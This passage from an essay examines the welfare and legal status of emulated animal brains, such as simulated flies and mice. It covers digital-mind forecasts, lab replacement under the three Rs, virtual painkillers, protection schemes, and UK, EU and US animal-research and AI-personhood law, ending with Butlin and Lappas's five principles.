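They also ask whether a given amount of computing power could support more welfare in many small minds or a few large ones. The answer depends on whether welfare grows faster or slower than the computing power needed as minds get larger. A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly, so suppose emulating a mouse takes 500 times as much computing power. If a mouse's feelings count 10,000 times as much as a fly's, as in the invented weights used earlier, a server full of mice would matter 20 times as much as the same server full of flies. If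 they count only 100 times as much, the server full of flies would matter five times as much.

The most detailed forecast of the number of digital minds, Shiller's *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026), is mostly about software other than emulated animals. Shiller suggests there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, though the plausible range covers several orders of magnitude. Shiller made one estimate from how people might use such systems and another from the likely supply of computer chips.

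Shiller uses "digital minds" to mean AI systems, conscious or not, that show enough of certain traits, such as lasting goals, a stable personality, the ability to learn, and general intelligence. In the middle of the forecast's range, most are virtual friends, personal secretaries, game characters and similar consumer products. AI replacements for workers and participants in large simulations make up most of the total only in less likely scenarios where the total is very high. The forecast counts digital minds roughly by the roles they fill, so one model that talks to people as a hundred different virtual friends counts as a hundred minds.

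We can therefore infer almost nothing from these figures about how many emulated mice there will be. Emulated mice would be of little use as workers, so demand would come mainly from laboratories. Computing power would also limit the numbers at first. If the computing power needed depends only on the number of neurons, the 14,000 processors used for the Fudan simulation could run about ten mice at natural speed, but with neurons far simpler than a faithful emulation would need. Hobbyists can already run simulated flies at home, so if emulated animals appear in very large numbers, flies will probably come first.

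## How should emulated animals be treated in laboratories and in law?

Laboratories would want emulated mice mainly as substitutes for living ones. A scientist could study fear by running a program instead of shocking or killing an animal. IEET's *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015), which introduces a talk by Sandberg, describes a perfect software copy as "the ideal lab animal". It also points out that an experiment too painful for a real mouse may be too painful for the copy.

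### Replacing the laboratory mouse

Since 1959, animal researchers have had three principles for limiting the harm they do, known as the three Rs. Butlin and Lappas summarise them as replacement (studying something other than an animal, such as a tissue sample), reduction (using fewer animals) and refinement (changing the procedure so that it hurts less).

Animals are hardest to replace in research on behaviour. An article in The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, explains why nothing could replace the mice in one set of behavioural studies. Tissue in a dish doesn't behave, invertebrates and immature mice behave differently, and computer models need a solid body of data first.

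A faithful emulation would be the first substitute that behaves like an adult mouse, so it might also suffer like one. How much this matters depends on the experiment. To find out whether a chemical damages the liver, researchers need only a model of a liver, which nobody thinks can suffer. To learn how a mouse finds its way home, they need to emulate much of its brain, but they don't need to hurt it. To test a new painkiller, they need an emulation in which an injury has all the effects it has in a living mouse. That emulation would suffer like the mouse it replaces if functionalists are right, but would be a perfect substitute that feels nothing if biological naturalists are right.

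Developing emulations also requires experiments on animals before it can spare any. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* reports a talk in which Sandberg said that scientists can't replace animal tests with simulations until the simulations are accurate, and that making them accurate will probably require animal tests. Researchers have to record neural activity in living mice, kill some of them to map their brains, and check the model's predictions by switching neurons on and off in others. If they want to use the emulation for pain research, they have to study some of those mice while they are in pain.

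The undecided person's figures from the earlier table allow a rough estimate of when developing an emulation would reduce suffering overall. That person puts the chance of feeling at 95% for a living mouse and about 26% for a faithful emulation. If a trial would hurt either of them equally, assuming it feels, then replacing one living mouse with one run of the emulation cuts the expected suffering by nearly three-quarters. If builders used 10,000 mice to develop the emulation, and those mice suffered as much as mice in the trial do, the emulation would have to replace about 13,700 others before it reduced expected suffering overall. Laboratories use millions of mice a year, so a successful emulation could reach that number quickly.

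But that assumes one run for each mouse spared. Software runs are cheap, and a researcher who would have used ten mice might run the trial a hundred times. With four or more runs for every mouse spared, the expected suffering would be higher than if the laboratory had kept using living mice. Reduction therefore matters even more for emulations than for animals, because the expense of buying, housing and feeding each subject no longer limits how many a laboratory uses.

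Running one emulated mouse a thousand times would also teach researchers less than they might expect, because all the observations would come from the same individual. To draw conclusions about mice in general, researchers would need to emulate many different mice, killing and mapping each one. Even on the hopeful estimate, each map would cost $100 million or more, so emulations won't soon replace the 20 or so mice in an ordinary experiment.

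### Pinching a virtual tail

In Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, Sandberg imagines pinching a laboratory rat's tail. The rat squeals and runs away, and animal research regulations treat such acts seriously. He then imagines using virtual-reality gloves to pinch a simulated rat's tail, and asks whether this is just as bad.

Live Science quotes a version with a mouse from Sandberg's 2014 paper, where he writes that "the same cruel impulse is present" whether the mouse is real or emulated. This may be true even if the emulated mouse feels nothing, and it is a good reason not to pinch its tail for fun. But a scientist who pinches a tail to test a painkiller has no cruel impulse towards either mouse. The moral question in a laboratory is whether the pinch hurts, and for that Sandberg relies on his rule of treating an emulation like the original animal.

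He allows an exception to that rule if there is evidence against consciousness. He told Ars Technica that electrical activity unlike anything in the real animal would suggest that the copy isn't close. Activity like an epileptic seizure would also suggest that it isn't conscious, though he would find that more worrying. The exception makes his rule more reasonable for today's emulated flies. Most of the neurons in Shiu's model never fire, unlike those in a living fly's brain, so Sandberg could excuse hobbyists from treating the model like a living fly.

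For emulations that might feel, Sandberg suggests virtual painkillers or leaving out the pain system. Real painkillers spread through the body, wear off and have side effects, whereas a programmer can block only the signals that correspond to pain, for as long as necessary. He thinks this could work far better than any drug. He also wants virtual animals to have a good quality of life, which might mean building them more interesting surroundings if the first ones are dull.

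The simplest way for programmers to block pain is to stop the virtual nerves that detect damage from firing, so that the emulated brain receives no signal of the injury. They could instead leave those nerves alone and block whatever makes the injury unpleasant. Some people with brain damage recognise a pinprick as painful but don't mind it, so recognising pain and minding it seem to be separable. But finding the right connections in a mouse would probably take experiments on living mice in pain. Stopping the nerves from firing is also safer, because a mistake with the second method could leave an emulation that still feels pain but no longer shows it.

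Bypassing an emulation's pain centres would not prevent fear, hunger or loneliness. Ars Technica points out that the idea assumes pain is an animal's only source of suffering. It also wouldn't help researchers who need the pain for their experiment. It would be most useful in research on vision, memory or navigation, where any pain is incidental. Much of the harm to living mice in such research comes from surgery to implant electrodes or a window in the skull. Researchers could read the voltage of any neuron in an emulated mouse without surgery. Restoring the mouse from a backup afterwards would not replace these precautions.

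### Who protects an animal that exists as a file?

Even a well-treated emulation would depend completely on the people running it. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski 2022) adapts a definition of this kind of vulnerability from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis. B is vulnerable to A if B lacks something it needs to flourish and can get it only from A, who is free to withhold it. B becomes less vulnerable if other people can supply the same thing, if the need is less important, or if rules limit A's choice.

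An emulated mouse would be extremely vulnerable, even compared with a living laboratory mouse. A living mouse depends on its keeper for food and shelter, but the keeper of an emulated mouse could also rewrite its memories, change how much an injury hurts or secretly make a thousand copies of it.

Chomanski doesn't think this makes creating emulations wrong in itself. He imagines a genie who offers to let a frozen human embryo grow up if a man called Balthasar agrees to have permanent remote control over the person's moods, character and intelligence, and the power to kill them. Balthasar may accept if everyone in his world can be trusted to act justly, but must refuse if everyone enjoys cruelty. In the real world, where most people fall between these extremes, Chomanski concludes that the answer depends on what stops people from abusing their power. He tells a similar story about stray kittens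 and puppies, and reaches the same conclusion about emulated animals.

A public authority could license builders, inspect them and punish abuse. Chomanski objects that officials are no better than the people they supervise, and that companies could influence who gets a licence. He cites studies that found no effect of mandatory abuse reporting or child protection investigations on children's wellbeing, and notes that nobody has a good way to measure how well research ethics boards protect research subjects.

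He therefore prefers several competing institutions to a central one. Humanlike emulations could earn money, pay a private agency to protect them, and switch to another if it did a bad job. They could also choose their citizenship, so governments would compete for their taxes. The agencies would have a financial reason to look for mistreated emulations, because each would be a potential customer.

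A mouse can't hire an agency or apply for citizenship, so Chomanski accepts that this scheme will probably not work for emulated animals. He suggests instead letting other people sue on the animal's behalf and keep part of the damages. This would reward anyone who uncovered abuse, but it would also give them a reason to hope for it. He suggests that companies selling liability insurance to builders might help limit this problem.

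His doubts about regulators are reasonable, but his alternatives have no track record. The lack of good evidence that ethics boards work doesn't show that they fail. Lawsuits would also bring back a central authority, since a court would have to decide whether an emulated mouse can suffer and what counts as abusing it. Outsiders also can't sue over an experiment they don't know about.

Unlike a cage, a computer can automatically record every run. If the law required builders to keep these records where they couldn't alter them, both inspectors and outside groups could check what had happened to each emulated mouse. Requiring such records seems more useful than choosing between regulators and lawsuits. Gizmodo quotes Metzinger's complaint that the first conscious machines would have "no political lobby" and no representative on any ethics committee. The records would at least give evidence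 to people who wanted to speak for them.

### A heaven for flies

So far the people who build and play with simulated flies have decided for themselves how to treat them. In Eon's March announcement, Andregg wrote that the company was working to give its fly "a rich environment, not just a test box", and that people who build this technology have to care about the beings they create. The announcement gives no details of the environment, which would probably make little difference to a fly that senses and remembers so little. It would have been more useful to say what evidence of suffering would make the company stop.

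The hobbyists who used the male fly map in September were less solemn. *Hát persze, hogy már rá is csatlakoztatták egy muslica agyát a Doomra*, a report on the Hungarian news site Qubit, describes how Wormuth followed his *Doom* fly with Stonkfly, which had $100 to trade in bitcoin. The program divided a price chart between the fly's two simulated eyes. A profit activated 15 reward neurons, and a loss activated two neurons that respond to unpleasant things. After a day, the fly had made a dollar. Someone else felt sorry for the flies in these harsh surroundings and built a fly heaven with flowering meadows and endless fruit trees.

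Qubit told readers that no conscious being was suffering in any of these projects, since a connectome is a map of connections, not a recording of a working brain. Mineault wrote that "virtual fly brains are not conscious" and that there is no fly "Torment Nexus", a term from an internet joke about companies that build the horrors science fiction warned them about. His reasons concern how the demonstrations work. They show that the virtual flies' behavior is poor evidence of feeling, but they don't show that feeling is impossible. Still, the chance is so small for these models that a flat "no" is a fair summary for the public.

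Webb's unease is mostly about people. He is uneasy partly because the connectome comes from a living animal, and he asks what will happen when the next one comes from a cat or a human baby if people show no respect for this one. He is also uneasy because it may be an ancestor of software that really can feel. He would like people to begin practising respect, gratitude and even forgiveness in small ways, perhaps through new rituals.

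Others have also argued for practice. *The case for emulating insect brains* (2018) argues that an accurate insect emulation might be conscious. It also warns that people could easily dismiss a human emulation as a nonhuman thing and subject it to painful experiments, and it calls for a proper ethical framework. Practice takes little effort, and Webb and Mineault could both be right. The danger is that a ritual replaces a rule, since thanking an emulated mouse before injuring it would do nothing for the mouse.

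Scientists at Janelia, where the map was made, were mostly pleased with the projects. Nelson Spruston, who runs the campus, told the New York Times, in a story carried by Business Standard, that they were fun and showed the power of open science. Arie Matsliah of Princeton University noted that the map had arrived just as AI coding tools became good enough to build a simulation from a few simple prompts. This will matter for regulating emulated animals because laws on animal research mostly control laboratories, and a hobbyist with a laptop can now do what recently took a research team.

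### What the law covers

Animal-research laws don't apply to any of these flies. They don't protect most living flies either, and they would not protect an emulated mouse.

Britain has some of the strictest rules on animal experiments. *The Interests of Digital Minds*, a paper on Bostrom's website, explains that every British experiment on living vertebrates or cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses, needs a licence and an assessment of its harms and benefits. The researchers and the building need licences too. The law behind these rules, the Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act of 1986, protects these animals only while they are "living". Under the Act, an animal stops living when its circulation stops for good or its brain is destroyed. Slicing up a mouse's brain for scanning therefore makes the mouse legally dead, even if an emulation of it is running. Ministers can extend the Act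 to other invertebrates without passing a new law, as they did for the common octopus in 1993. An emulated mouse isn't an invertebrate, so Parliament would probably have to change the Act to include it.

The European Union's 2010 directive similarly covers live vertebrates and live cephalopods. It includes larval fish once they can feed themselves, so it protects some living zebrafish that Birch doesn't yet count as sentience candidates. The directive also requires researchers to use a scientifically satisfactory method that involves no live animals wherever possible. A sufficiently accurate emulation of a mouse would be such a method, so European law would leave emulations unprotected and also push laboratories to use them in painful experiments.

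That would still be the right result if the only choice were between one living mouse and one emulated mouse. But once a laboratory switched to emulated mice, the directive's limits on pain and on the number of animals would no longer apply, so it could run the painful trial a million times without seeking approval.

In the United States, even living mice have little protection. As Chomanski notes, the Animal Welfare Act excludes the rats and mice that laboratories use most, and some scholars think officials enforce it too weakly. Research funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH) must follow a separate policy that covers all live vertebrates. A private company that bred its own mice and took no NIH money could avoid both sets of rules while building an emulation, and neither would apply to the emulation itself.

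The American states of Idaho, North Dakota and Utah passed laws in 2022, 2023 and 2024 respectively to stop AI from becoming a legal person, meaning something that can hold rights, own property or go to court in its own name. All three laws also exclude animals and inanimate objects, so they would probably exclude a copied mouse brain whether or not it counts as artificial intelligence, which is debatable.

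These laws would not prevent a state from protecting emulated mice. Living dogs aren't legal persons, yet people can go to prison for torturing them. A legislature could make it a crime to cause an emulated animal needless suffering without giving the animal any rights. The personhood laws would mainly obstruct arrangements in which an emulation acts for itself, such as Chomanski's protection contracts. His proposal for animals might still work if a state gave the right to sue to the human who brings the case. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further and declare that AI systems are not sentient, though legislators have no better way than anyone else of knowing whether software can feel. Such a declaration would be a greater obstacle to protecting emulated animals, because suffering is the usual reason for protecting animals.

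The simplest change would be to extend existing animal-research law to any whole-brain emulation of a species it already protects. This would cover emulated mice and adult fish but not hobbyists' emulated flies. The law would have to define "whole-brain" carefully, or a company could leave out a minor brain region and claim the rules didn't apply. It would also have to cover anyone who runs such an emulation, at home or in a laboratory.

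Birch's run-ahead principle is one reason to write such a law early, and Bradley and Saad give another. They point out that useful emulations are not imminent, so people have no incentive yet to discount the emulations' interests. Once drug companies depend on emulated mice, they will have a financial incentive to believe that the mice feel nothing.

### Five principles for a laboratory with a mouse

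Until the law changes, laboratories have only voluntary standards. Butlin and Lappas proposed five principles in 2025 for organisations that study consciousness in AI or might create it by accident. They were thinking mainly of AI companies, but the principles are easy to apply to a laboratory emulating a mouse.

| Principle | What it would require of the laboratory |
|---|---|
| Objectives | Give priority to research on how to recognise and prevent suffering in emulations, and on the benefits and risks of conscious ones |
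| Development | Build a mouse that may be conscious only if that research needs it, and limit how many copies run, for how long and for what |
| Phased approach | Understand simpler emulations before starting on the mouse, check for consciousness at several stages, and consult outside experts |
| Knowledge sharing | Publish what it learns, but keep details that would let careless people copy a conscious mouse |
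| Communication | Admit uncertainty, and avoid confident claims that the mouse is conscious or that it could not be |

Taken literally, the development principle would rule out the use that most people hope for, which is replacing laboratory animals. Butlin and Lappas say that organisations should build conscious systems at present only if the work contributes significantly to understanding or protecting such systems, and testing arthritis drugs doesn't. They also think that using large numbers of probably conscious systems is very unlikely to be justified, and replacing laboratory mice would require large numbers.

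This seems too strict for emulated animals. A company can usually decide not to build a conscious chatbot without hurting anything, but a laboratory that decides not to use an emulated mouse may injure a living one instead. The cost-benefit analysis that Butlin and Lappas recommend should therefore count both the living animals that an emulation would spare and those used to build it. Their warning about exaggerated benefits still applies, so a laboratory should have to show that it has stopped using the living mice it claims to spare.

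Other requirements fit emulated mice well. Butlin and Lappas apply the three Rs to systems that may be conscious, so a laboratory would have to use a model of a single brain region wherever that could answer the question. The phased approach guards against what AI researchers call an overhang, when a small change could suddenly release a system's hidden abilities. For example, an emulated mouse might lie still for months because of one bad setting and wake up when somebody corrected it. If a laboratory came to believe that it had accidentally built a conscious mouse, it should generally pause the work. It would need to settle beforehand who decides and whether stopping means saving the mouse or deleting it.

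The principle on sharing knowledge will be less popular with scientists. Eon's critics wanted more technical detail so that other groups could check its results, and anyone can download the male fly's connectome. If a system's builders believed it was conscious, Butlin and Lappas would share its full details only with vetted experts and authorities. A laboratory that emulated a mouse could publish its testing methods and results, and let outside scientists run their own checks on its computers without giving them a copy of the emulation. This would make the work harder to reproduce, but an emulation that can suffer is hard to take back once people have downloaded it.

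Eon's announcement probably would not meet the standard for communication, although Andregg did admit uncertainty about the fly's experience. The same standard would apply if a company one day wanted to reassure customers that its emulated mice were only software. Butlin and Lappas would let the company explain why it thinks the mice feel nothing, as long as it didn't sound more certain than the evidence allows.

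They suggest that investors and other funders could require organisations to adopt the principles. A research charity could do this now by adding a condition to its grants for mapping the mouse brain. That would reach most university laboratories, but not a privately funded company or a hobbyist who had obtained the emulation file.
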